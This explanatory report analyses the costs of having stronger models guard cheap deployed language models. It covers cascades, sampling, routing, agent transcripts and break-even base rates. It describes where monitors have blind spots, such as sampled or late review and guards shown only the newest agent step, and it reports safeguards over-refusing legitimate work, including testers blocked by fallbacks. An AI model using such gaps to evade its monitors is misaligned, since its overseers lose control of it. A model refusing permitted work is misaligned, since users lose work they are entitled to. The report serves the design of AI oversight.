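# When it pays to guard a cheap AI model with a stronger, more expensive one

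## What does it mean to guard a cheap model with a stronger one?

Guarding a cheap AI model with a stronger one means having a more capable, more expensive model check what the cheap one receives, writes or does. Companies with many users often answer them with small, fast language models, which cost little but make more mistakes than the best models. A stronger model can catch some of those mistakes before they do damage, but checking an answer often costs more than producing it.

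For example, an online shop might run its customer-service assistant on a small model. A customer writes that a parcel never came and asks for a refund. The small model drafts a reply promising one by tomorrow. Before the customer sees the reply, a larger model reads the customer's message, the draft and the shop's refund rules. The rules allow a refund only once the courier has confirmed the loss, so the larger model blocks the draft, and the shop's software passes the customer to a human agent.

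The small model in this story is the deployed model, which answers the user or acts for the user. The larger one is a guard, meaning any model or detector that checks the deployed model's inputs, outputs or actions. Researchers and engineers also call a guard a monitor, classifier, reviewer or guardrail. A stronger guard is one that is more capable than the deployed model.

The delivery company DoorDash built something close to this for its couriers. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a support chatbot that answers from the company's help articles, and a guard that every reply must pass before it reaches a courier. The engineers worried mainly about replies that sounded right but had no basis in the articles. They first tried a more sophisticated guard, but added delay and heavy use of the model made it "prohibitively expensive",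 so they used a cheaper one.

Guards can check different parts of an exchange. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails* distinguishes checks on the user's message, on the final answer, and on tool calls, in which the model takes an action such as issuing a refund. Some guards, including Anthropic's newer classifiers, read the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless when read without the question.

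They also differ in how they reach a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the written rule behind the labels. It is quick and cheap, but it has to be retrained whenever the rule changes. A reasoning guard takes the rule as part of its input and reasons about how it applies to the case before giving a verdict. The shop could change its refund policy in the morning and have the guard apply it by noon. The drawback is that the guard has to read the rule and write out its reasoning on every check.

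### Why providers deploy cheap models

Companies use cheap models mainly because of volume. A company can hardly offer unlimited free chats on its most expensive model. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 1 billion people a week and promised free users unlimited text chats. Those chats run on GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes as the fastest and cheapest of its family.

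Businesses that pay for AI per request are in a similar position. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, Luna makes a broader range of applications practical to run at scale. Speed also matters. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* recommends the small model of the same name for chat, voice agents and live support, where a customer is waiting.

The shop chose a small model to avoid paying large-model prices on every message, and running a large guard on every message brings those prices back. The problem remains as small models get cheaper. The usual measure is overhead, the cost of guarding divided by the cost of running the deployed model on the same traffic. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that the price of Luna fell by roughly 80% in July 2026. For a business that ran Luna under a guard whose price didn't change, the total bill fell,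 but overhead rose about fivefold because the same guarding cost was divided by a much smaller model cost.

### Tokens and prices

Providers charge for language models by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page of 10 kilobytes at about 2,500 tokens, or four characters each. Input tokens are the ones a model reads and output tokens the ones it writes. Output costs more, five times as much for each of Anthropic's current models. OpenAI gives the charge for a request as a sum, which amounts to

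charge = (input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached-input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

with each price in dollars per million tokens. Suppose the shop's assistant runs on Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. If it reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200, the exchange costs $0.0002, a fiftieth of a cent.

Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, costs $4 and $20, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A stronger guard from the same company therefore costs 40 or 80 times as much per token as the model it would check. OpenAI's *Pricing* showed a similar gap in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20 and GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50.

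Running a guard, like running any other model, costs money for the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) prices these separately, counts any written justification as part of the writing, and multiplies the writing cost when the guard gives several verdicts for averaging. The writing cost can be cut to almost nothing, since the guard only needs to write "allow" or "block". The reading cost is harder to avoid because the guard has to read a conversation to judge it.

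Reasoning tokens, which a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, count as output and can make the written part large again. If Opus 5.5 writes 500 of them before a one-word verdict, they cost one cent, fifty times what the shop paid for the answer under review.

Prompt caching, however, can make a guard cheaper to run. The provider stores text that a model has already processed and charges much less when the same text is sent again. This suits guards because their instructions hardly change from one check to the next. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal input price for cached text on Opus 5.5, so a 3,000-token rulebook costs 1.2 cents to read afresh and 0.06 cents to read from the cache. Storing the text costs a quarter more than ordinary input if it is kept for five minutes, and twice as much as ordinary input if it is kept for an hour.

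Caching also helps with long conversations. In a ten-message chat, a guard that checks each message once reads ten messages' worth of text. If it rereads the whole conversation after every message, as it may need to when harm builds up gradually, it reads 55 messages' worth, and a cache could already hold most of that text.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A guard's cost means little without some measure of its accuracy. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 exchanges at the shop would do harm, by promising money the shop does not owe or giving away another customer's address. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is then 0.1%. If the guard catches 9 of the 10, its recall, the share of harmful cases that it catches, is 90%. If it also flags 100 of the 9,990 harmless exchanges, its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is about 1%.

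The guard has raised 109 flags, and 100 of them are wrong, even though both figures sound respectable. Harmless exchanges so outnumber harmful ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. With a tenth of the false-positive rate, about half of the flags would still be wrong. When a flag means that a customer gets no answer, these mistakes are as much a drawback of guarding as the price of the tokens.

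The names of these measures vary. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of how reliably language models spot misbehaviour, reports a miss rate, which is 100% minus recall, and a false-alarm rate. *BELLS-O* (2026) scores guards on detection and false positives, and also reports their delay and price. Including delay and price brings the comparison closer to the choice a provider faces, because even a guard with excellent recall is no use in live support if the customer leaves before it finishes.

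### Four ways to use the stronger model

The shop in the opening example had the stronger model check everything, using a blocking check, which must finish before the answer appears or the action runs. The provider therefore pays for a full reading of every exchange, including the harmless ones. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, recorded in *Output guardrails* that it chose one combined check on answers over several, partly to save tokens and time. A check on the user's message can instead run alongside the deployed model, as it does by default in OpenAI's developer kit. This shortens the wait, but the model may have spent tokens or used a tool by the time the guard flags the message.

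Alternatively, the guards can form a cascade, in which a cheap guard checks all the traffic and passes only some of it to a stronger, costlier one. The share it passes on is the escalation rate, so a guard that passes on 50 of every 1,000 exchanges has a rate of 5%. DoorDash's cheaper design was a cascade. Jia and colleagues describe a first check that measures how closely a reply resembles the help articles. A language model then reads only the replies that fail it. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find conversations about biology or self-harm and passes those to a reasoning guard.

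The first screen can be even smaller, such as a probe, which is a very small detector that reads the deployed model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and so adds almost no computation. The first screen in a cascade can raise many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check, which the user need never know about. But it must miss few of the cases it is meant to catch, because the stronger guard never checks what the first screen lets through. The recall of the whole cascade can therefore be no higher than that of the first screen.

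A provider can also let the answers go out and have the stronger model read a sample of them later. This is after-the-fact review, and the share it reads is the sampling rate. The shop might review 2% of the day's conversations each night. It would save money because the stronger model would read fewer exchanges, and each would cost less to review because work that can wait is cheaper. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of delayed requests, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts on eligible background requests of 30% with a two-hour completion window and 40% with an eight-hour one.

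Late review cannot stop the bad refund promise, because the customer has already read it. It can show that the assistant has been making such promises all week, so that the shop can correct the assistant's instructions, write to the customers or close an abusive account. DoorDash combines late review with the cascade. Its staff read a random sample of transcripts, while automated monitors, some of which use a more sophisticated language model with a prompt, track the chatbot's quality. Late review also requires someone to keep the conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that using its Fable models requires, by default, 30 days' retention for safety monitoring.

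When the stronger model reviews exchanges and how many it reviews are separate choices. A provider could have it review every exchange an hour later, or hold a random tenth of responses until it has checked them.

The last option drops the check and has the stronger model answer in place of the cheap one. A router, a component that decides which model answers a request, sends difficult or delicate messages to the stronger model and the rest to the cheap one. For each message sent to the stronger model, the provider pays the higher price for a whole answer but doesn't pay for a cheap draft that a guard may reject. In September 2025 OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's reason was that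 its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Willison (2025) quotes the head of ChatGPT as saying that the first tests routed each message separately and changed the model only temporarily.

OpenAI has since stopped automatically switching certain queries from users of ChatGPT's free and low-cost Go plans to reasoning models, according to Somatirtha's *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model*, which cites Wired. Those users can now press a Think button on harder questions to get more reasoning from Luna, the same small model.

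Routing for safety can also send a question from a stronger model to a weaker one. When safeguards on Fable 5.2 flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, a less capable Claude model often answers it. The concern is that a very capable model could help someone cause harm, so a weaker answer is safer. With a customer-service model, the concern is usually that the model isn't capable enough to notice its own mistakes.

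### When the guard is the smaller model

In many published systems, the guard is smaller than the model it watches. OpenAI's guide suggests running a lightweight model as a guard before calling an expensive one. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* tells developers to screen users' messages with Haiku 5.5 before they reach the main model. Anthropic's classifiers also cost less to run than the Claude models they protect.

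These systems still bear on the opposite case, because the bill has the same structure. Let *s* be the share of traffic that the guard reads, *v* the amount of text it handles for each unit that the deployed model handles, and *r* the guard's price per token divided by the deployed model's. Then, roughly,

overhead = *s* × *v* × *r*

and only *r* depends on which model is the expensive one. With Haiku 5.5 guarding Opus 5.5, *r* is 1/40. Swap the two and it is 40, so the same guarding routine on the same traffic has an overhead 1,600 times as large. Lessons about cutting *s* and *v*, by escalating less or reading less, therefore carry over, and they matter far more in the second case. A provider whose guard costs a fortieth as much as its main model can simply check everything. One whose guard costs forty times as much has to ration it.

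Other things that are true of a small guard on a large model are not true of a large guard on a small one. A small guard that stops a malicious request before it reaches a large model can save the cost of running that model, and so may partly pay for itself. A large guard that stops a request to a small model saves only a fiftieth of a cent. The recall of a small guard also doesn't show how much a large one would catch. Published tests of large guards are limited, again because of cost. *AutoMonitor-Bench* mostly tested models priced below $10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Opus 5.5, citing the expense of deploying guards.

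## What does a stronger check add to the cost of a cheap answer?

A check by a stronger model usually costs several times as much as the answer, and with the cheapest models of late 2026 it can cost more than 20 times as much. The rough formula *s* × *v* × *r* gives the general shape of the bill but treats all tokens alike. In practice the deployed model reads and writes while the guard mostly reads, and writing is the expensive part. For one exchange that the guard checks in full:

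answer cost = prompt × *a* + answer × *b*

guard cost = (prompt + answer + policy) × *c* + (reasoning + verdict) × *d*

overhead = guard cost ÷ answer cost

Each word stands for a number of tokens. The deployed model's input and output prices are *a* and *b*, and the guard's are *c* and *d*. The policy is the guard's own instructions, such as the shop's refund rules.

### A worked example at round prices

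Suppose the cheap model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and the guard costs $5 and $25. These are the list prices of two slightly older Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5. If the prompt, including the assistant's instructions and any documents it needs, is 2,000 tokens and the answer is 500, the cheap model costs $0.0020 for the prompt and $0.0025 for the answer, or $0.0045 in total.

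The guard reads all 2,500 tokens for $0.0125, and its one-word verdict costs almost nothing, so the check adds about 280% to the cost of the cheap answer. That is well below the 500% that the price gap might suggest, because the guard only has to read the answer. Reading the 500-token answer with the guard costs $0.0025, the same as writing it with the cheap model.

If the guard writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the check costs another $0.0075. This raises the total cost of the check to $0.0200 and the overhead to about 440%.

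Neither figure includes the cost of processing the policy. A thousand tokens of rules would add $0.0050 to each check without caching, which is more than the cost of the answer. With caching, at a tenth of the input price, they would add $0.0005.

### The same exchange at current prices

Anthropic released its new small model in October 2026 at a tenth of its predecessor's price (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*), so the answer in the example now costs $0.00045. The prices of stronger models have not fallen nearly as much. The table uses the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, which compares that model with the current range, and again leaves out the policy.

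| Deployed model and stronger guard | Guard's price, input / output | Check with one-word verdict | Check with 300 reasoning tokens | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-price pair | $5 / $25 | $0.0125 | $0.0200 | 280% to 440% |
| Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.0050 | $0.0080 | 1,100% to 1,800% |
| Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.0100 | $0.0160 | 2,200% to 3,600% |
| Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.0200 | $0.0320 | 4,400% to 7,100% |

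For a million exchanges, the answers would cost $450 and the checks by Opus 5.5 with reasoning would cost $16,000. Buying from OpenAI would hardly change this, because GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol the same as Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra the same as Fable 5.2.

The newest models may not offer the cheaper kind of check, which is one without reasoning. Anthropic lists thinking, its name for reasoning, as always on for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from low to max for that model, with no way to turn reasoning off. The older Opus 5 can run without thinking, which can make it the cheaper guard even though it costs more per token. It then checks the example exchange for $0.0125, and Opus 5.5 costs less than that only if it reasons for fewer than 125 tokens.

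The deployed model may also reason before it answers, and Willison found that users can't turn reasoning off in Haiku 5.5. If Haiku wrote 500 reasoning tokens before its answer, the exchange would cost $0.0007, and the overhead of an Opus 5.5 check with reasoning would drop from about 3,600% to about 2,300%. The check would still cost $0.0160, assuming the guard didn't read Haiku's reasoning. Overhead helps compare designs, but a company setting a budget also needs to know the dollar cost of each check.

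Models split text into tokens differently, so a company should count tokens separately for the guard and the deployed model. In Willison's test, the same long prompt came to about 1.25 times as many tokens on Haiku 5.5 as on Haiku 4.5.

### What moves the figure

The added cost depends most on the ratio of the guard's price to the model's, and even a small guard adds noticeably to the cost of a model as cheap as Haiku 5.5. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists one host's price for OpenAI's small open-weight reasoning guard as $0.07 for input and $0.20 for output. This guard is presumably weaker than Haiku 5.5, but it would still add about 50% to the cost of the example answer if it reasoned for 300 tokens.

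The ratio can also change with prompt length. Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, while the price of Opus 5.5 stays the same, so the ratio falls from 40 to 8. But about 90% of requests to earlier Haiku models had prompts below that limit, according to *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Below that limit, longer prompts raise the overhead. If Haiku 5.5, working as a support assistant, reads 10,000 tokens of help articles and writes a 200-token reply, having Opus 5.5 read both would cost about 37 times as much as the original answer. For a 200-token request that leads to a 2,000-token letter, the multiple is less than nine. When the checker has no policy to read and gives a one-word verdict, the overhead lies between a fifth of the price ratio, when nearly all the tokens are output, and the full ratio, when nearly all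 are input.

Most traffic is probably nearer the expensive end. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues observe in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that input makes up the vast majority of the tokens a model processes. They were studying guards weaker than the deployed model, but the share of input tokens doesn't depend on the guard. A support company could save a good deal by giving its guard only the passage the reply relies on, but the guard would then miss replies that break a rule found elsewhere in the articles.

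The length of the guard's reasoning is the hardest part of its cost to predict. Generating 300 tokens of reasoning costs as much as reading another 1,500 tokens of conversation. At 2,000 reasoning tokens, the Opus 5.5 check would cost $0.05, more than 100 times the price of the answer. Willison had Haiku 5.5 draw a pelican and paid 0.09 cents at its lowest effort setting and 3.4 cents at its highest, a 36-fold difference. That task isn't much like judging a refund, but it shows how much the effort setting can change the cost.

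*Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort and always thinks at high effort. Low effort therefore suits a guard whose cases are mostly easy. But the model decides which cases are simple, so it may not think about a harmful exchange that looks routine. A company can also cap the guard's output, but Anthropic's *Migration guide* notes that the cap covers both thinking and reply. If the cap is too low, the guard could run out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

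Caching and batch discounts reduce the cost of a check less than one might hope. The customer's message and the answer are new in every exchange, so a cache can't make them cheaper to read. The guard also can't use the deployed model's cache, because a cache holds internal computations specific to one model. Even when the 3,000-token rulebook is cached for the guard, reading it costs Opus 5.5 $0.0006, which can be more than the answer costs when Haiku 5.5 is the deployed model.

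Checks that can wait qualify for the batch price, and Anthropic lets customers combine that discount with caching. Suppose Opus 5.5 reads the rulebook from the cache, reads the example exchange and reasons for 300 tokens, all at half price. The check costs $0.0083, about 18 times the cost of the answer. Without the reasoning, it would cost about 12 times as much as the answer. The available discounts can roughly halve the bill, but saving more requires a cheaper guard or fewer checks.

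### Agents and the re-reading problem

A guard has much more to read when it checks an agent, which is a model that carries out a task by calling tools over many steps. Each tool call and its result add to the transcript, and the guard may need the whole transcript to judge the latest action. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if the user asked for it twenty steps ago, but the guard has to read that far back to find the request.

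Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and each adds 1,000 tokens, of which the agent writes 200 and the tools return 800. A guard that rereads everything after every step reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 50,000. For *n* steps of *k* tokens the total is

*k* × *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2

or 1,275,000 tokens here. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long needs about four times as much reading. At Opus 5.5's input price, the guard costs $5.10, compared with $0.20 for reading the finished transcript once.

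The agent has the same problem, since it also needs the transcript at every step. If it runs on Haiku 5.5 without caching, the task costs about $0.13, so the overhead is about 3,900%, close to the price ratio. The overhead stays at that level until the transcript passes 100,000 tokens, after about 100 steps. It then falls because Haiku 5.5 has a higher price for long prompts. The guard's dollar cost keeps growing throughout.

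Caching cuts the guard's reading cost from $5.10 to about $0.50 at Opus 5.5's cache prices. Reading and storing the new text costs $0.25 over the whole task, and rereading the old text costs about the same. The agent's own bill falls to about $0.02 if it uses caching too. Each step must come before the cache expires, which means within five minutes of the last one on the cheaper storage option.

Even with caching, the cost of the guard's reading grows with the square of the number of steps, though it starts much lower. For a 200-step task, the reading would cost about $5, including $4 for cached text, compared with $80 without the cache. The cost of the guard's reasoning grows in proportion to the number of steps. At 300 tokens a check, reasoning adds $0.30 to the 50-step task.

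Reading the whole transcript only after every tenth step takes 150,000 tokens and costs $0.60 without caching, which is still more than checking every step with caching. It would also let up to nine actions run before the next check. Showing the guard only the newest step would reduce the reading to 50,000 tokens, but the guard might then miss harm that the agent did across several innocent-looking steps.

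### List prices and running costs

The sums so far use list prices, which are what a company like the shop pays. For an AI company that guards its own models, the relevant figure is its marginal cost, which is what it spends to process one more request. Price and marginal cost can move separately. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July 2026, iClarified (2026), a technology news site, reported that improvements to low-level code had reduced the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%. OpenAI may have made other savings earlier, so the gap between these two figures doesn't reveal its profit margin. But Axios also described a price war, with cheaper Chinese open-weight models putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

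Some prices are even further from the running cost. OpenAI charges nothing for its small moderation model, a guard much weaker than the models whose traffic it screens, so its overhead at list price is zero, though OpenAI still has to run it. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) states that promotional prices are temporary and not list prices, and Anthropic negotiates volume discounts with large customers case by case. The price of an open-weight guard is probably a better guide to its running cost, since several companies can host the same model and compete for customers.

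The marginal cost of a check also depends on how busy the company's chips are. Reviewing the day's conversations at night, on chips that would otherwise sit idle, may cost little more than the electricity. When the chips are fully used, each check displaces a request that a customer would have paid for, so the real cost is closer to the list price.

Outsiders can rarely work out these figures. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, estimate that inference costs rise by about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weaker model, guards Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They give only illustrative costs for several of their own detectors because the true costs would reveal confidential details of the models. Opus 5.5 is priced at 40 times as much as Haiku 5.5, but it may therefore need well over or well under 40 times as much computation.

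### Costs outside the token bill

Human review may cost as much as the guard. The shop's guard raised 109 flags in 10,000 exchanges, 100 of them false. If a reviewer takes two minutes over each flag and costs $30 an hour, reviewing the flags costs $109. Using the token counts from the example, the answers cost $4.50 on Haiku 5.5, and the Opus 5.5 checks cost $160. A guard with a tenth of the false-positive rate would raise about 19 flags. This would save the shop $90 on review, so it could pay over 50% more for the more accurate guard without increasing its total cost.

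Someone also has to decide how suspicious an exchange must look before the guard flags it, and then keep revising that threshold. Anthropic adjusted the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after release to reduce false positives substantially. Its verification programmes also let security teams and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards if the standard ones interfere with legitimate work. Each application adds work for the company and the customer.

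New models bring more testing. Anthropic advises developers moving to Opus 5 to retest the effort settings on their own cases instead of keeping those they chose for an older model. It promises to keep Opus 5, released in July 2026, available only until July 2027, so a company that builds a guard on it may have to repeat its tests within a year or so.

Good tests are expensive mainly because people have to prepare them. Running Opus 5.5 on 5,000 test exchanges costs $80 at the example's rate, but having people label those exchanges at $1 each costs $5,000. Ordinary test cases aren't enough if users may try to get around the guard. Cunningham and colleagues tested their detectors on attacks that people had designed against other guards, and caution that skilled testers still need to attack the new detectors directly.

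The cost of testing doesn't depend on traffic, so it adds more to each exchange in a small service than in a large one. The $5,000 of labelling adds half a cent per exchange if the service handles a million exchanges, which is about 11 times the price of the answer. At 100 million exchanges, it adds about a ninth of that price.

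## When does the check prevent more loss than it costs?

A check by a stronger model pays for itself when the average loss it prevents is larger than its full cost, which includes its mistakes and the wait as well as the tokens. Per request, the condition is

base rate × extra recall × loss avoided > price of the check + cost of false alarms + cost of delay

Extra recall is the share of harmful cases that only the guard catches. The cost of false alarms is the false-positive rate multiplied by the cost of one false alarm.

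Take the guard from the round-price example, which checked an exchange for $0.0125 with a one-word verdict. Suppose it is the only guard, it catches 80% of harmful exchanges, and each of those would have cost $500. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of requests, at $1 each, which is what two minutes of a reviewer's time cost in the earlier example. False alarms then add $0.0010 per request and bring the total to $0.0135. Leaving delay aside,

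break-even base rate = $0.0135 ÷ (0.8 × $500) ≈ 0.000034

or about 1 in 30,000.

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones. The guard catches 80 of them and prevents $40,000 of loss for $13,500. At 1 in 100,000, it catches eight and prevents $4,000 of loss for the same $13,500. A company that doesn't know its base rate could find out by running the guard over old traffic. Checking 300,000 past exchanges would cost $3,750, or half that at batch prices. At the break-even rate, the guard would flag about eight harmful exchanges and about 300 harmless ones.

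If the wait makes one customer in 10,000 abandon a purchase that would have earned the shop $20, the delay adds $0.0020 to the cost of each request and raises the break-even rate a little further, to about 1 in 26,000.

### The gain over a cheaper guard

Few companies start with no guard. Suppose the shop already runs a small one that costs next to nothing and catches 60% of harmful exchanges. If the stronger guard catches 80%, including everything the small one catches, it adds only 20 percentage points, and the break-even rate rises fourfold to about 1 in 7,400. If the two guards' mistakes are unrelated, the stronger one catches 80% of the 40% that the small one misses. That adds 32 points, and the break-even rate is about 1 in 12,000. The shop has to run both guards on the same cases to find out which of these applies, because each guard's recall alone doesn't show how much their catches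 overlap.

The last few points of recall can be very expensive. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, asked general-purpose models whether prompts were harmful, with no deployed model to guard. Having three models vote raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94% on a set of 100 harmful and harmless prompts. At $0.0125 each, the two extra checks would break even on those four points of recall if 1 in 800 prompts were harmful and each missed one cost $500. With so few prompts, the four-point gain could be luck.

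*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for companies that save money by moving some rules from a language-model judge to ordinary code, which costs almost nothing to run. Each check moved saves the judge's price, but some of those checks needed the judge, and the code can miss harm that the judge would have caught. When Claude Sonnet decided alone which rules in regulatory text could be handled by code, about one in nine of the rules it assigned to code needed the judge. At that error rate, replacing a judge that costs $0.0125 per check loses money once the expected loss per wrongly moved check exceeds about 11 cents. For a $500 harm, that threshold corresponds to a base rate of harm of about 1 in 4,400.

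### Rare losses of millions

The break-even rate is inversely proportional to the size of the loss. It is about 1 in 59 million for a $1 million loss and about 1 in 590 million for a $10 million loss. At the second rate, a company that handles a million requests a day would receive a harmful request about once every 20 months.

No company can measure a rate that low from its own experience. If it handles *n* requests without an incident, it can be 95% confident, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. This company would need about 1.8 billion clean requests, or nearly five years of traffic, to show that the guard wasn't worth buying, and by then it would have replaced both models several times. It therefore has to guess the rate from what its model can do and who might want to misuse it. A guess that is wrong by a factor of ten can easily change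 whether the guard seems worth buying.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it guarded the model with smaller classifiers that initially sent almost all biology queries to a weaker fallback model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

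A large enough possible loss can justify many false alarms, even when that loss is very unlikely. At launch, Anthropic said that at least one Fable 5 safeguard triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. If every trigger were false and cost $1 in annoyance, false alarms would cost at most $0.05 a session, four times the price of the $0.0125 check. A guard with 80% recall would still justify that $0.05 if just 1 in 16 billion sessions would otherwise lead to a $1 billion loss. But a large possible loss doesn't make every false alarm necessary. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

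### Why most flags are false

Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are correct:

correct share = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

About 7% of the example guard's flags are correct at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and under 1% are correct at 1 in 100,000. Better recall hardly helps, because even perfect recall would raise the share of correct flags only to 9% at the 1 in 10,000 rate. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 44% at that same base rate.

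Computer security faced this problem decades ago with software that watches networks for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that false alarms limit the usefulness of such software more than missed attacks do. Axelsson's example, reprinted in Beznosov's *Intrusion Detection* (2012), has a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it raised one on 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms well before the share of real ones fell that low, even if they had time to investigate them all.

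Recent tests of guards for AI agents often assume that harm occurs in far more than 1 in 10,000 runs. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge caught 95.4% of rule-breaking agent runs and flagged 5.6% of the others. If 8.1% of runs break the rules, as *StepShield* assumes, 60% of the judge's flags would be correct. If only 1 in 10,000 did, about one flag in 590 would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a base rate of 8%, taken from the share of user queries that are malicious. The same arithmetic applies whether the guard is stronger or weaker than the model it watches.

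Published recall figures can mislead in a similar way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports recall with false positives capped at 10% of harmless transcripts. If a tenth of harmless requests caused a false alarm costing $1 each, this would add $0.10 per request, eight times the price of the example check. The break-even rate would rise to about 1 in 3,600, with recall still at 80%.

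The next table shows how many false flags the example guard raises for each correct one when it only just breaks even.

| Loss per harmful case | Break-even base rate | False flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 30,000 | 37 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 3 million | 3,700 |
| $1 million | 1 in 59 million | 74,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 590 million | 740,000 |

In every row, false alarms make up only about 7% of the cost, and the checks make up the rest. But a reviewer who has dismissed tens of thousands of false alarms may well dismiss a correct flag too. If reviewers dismiss half of the correct flags, the system's recall drops from 80% to 40% and the break-even rate doubles.

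If the guard blocks requests without a reviewer, each false alarm refuses a harmless request. A refusal costs the company $1 if one refused customer in 200 leaves and each customer is worth $200. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its earlier classifiers, which were cheaper to run than the models they guarded, increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%. At $1 each, those refusals would cost $0.0038 per request. The example exchange costs $0.018 on Opus 5.5, and 23.7% of that is $0.0043, so the refusals would cost nearly as much as the added computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) says both increases limited how practical the earlier system was to deploy.

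*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is expensive, while responding to none makes the detector useless. A less disruptive response helps. Anthropic sends flagged biology questions to a weaker model, which probably annoys users less than a refusal, so the company can tolerate more false flags.

### Why a company may buy too little

These calculations count the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A company that considers only its own money will leave out harm to other people unless it expects to pay for it. Suppose a chatbot helps someone write a scam message that costs a stranger $500, and that victims trace the harm to the company and win full damages in one case out of five. The company expects to pay $100 per case, so its break-even rate is about 1 in 5,900, compared with 1 in 30,000 when the whole loss is counted. If the true rate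 lies between the two, the check saves money overall but loses money for the company.

Economists call such costs to outsiders externalities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the idea to AI and adds that companies may spend too little on safety when harm appears long after the decision that caused it. It also warns that competition can discourage safety spending, though it found no direct studies of such spending in the AI market.

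Customers see the drawbacks of guarding more easily than the benefits. They notice a refusal at once and a higher price on the next invoice, but nobody sees the scams that guarding prevents. Fable 5's safeguards also hindered professional testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

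A company's limited wealth can weaken its incentive further. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) discusses "judgment-proof" firms, which couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. A company with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, even if it causes $1 billion of damage. With the example guard, its break-even rate would be 1 in 590 million based on its own loss, but 1 in 59 billion based on the whole loss. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance can correct this if premiums fall when companies take more care. A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against losses it would never pay, so Trout favours mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks.

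Companies don't always underspend, though. The shop that promises a refund it doesn't owe loses its own money, so it has good reason to count the loss in full. Trout also finds that the market gives companies a stronger incentive to take care when the victims are customers, because people avoid products they know to be unsafe. If products are easy to substitute, companies may even compete by taking more care than is worthwhile. Reputation is a weaker incentive when a whole industry shares it, because the company that causes an accident bears only part of the damage to public trust.

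*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines spending on safety training, rather than guards, to prevent everyday errors such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. In this economic model, the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, because they pay for accidents and compete with one another. The company supplying the AI may invest too little because its fees don't capture the full benefit. By the same reasoning, a shop may have more reason to pay for a guard than the lab that sells it the AI.

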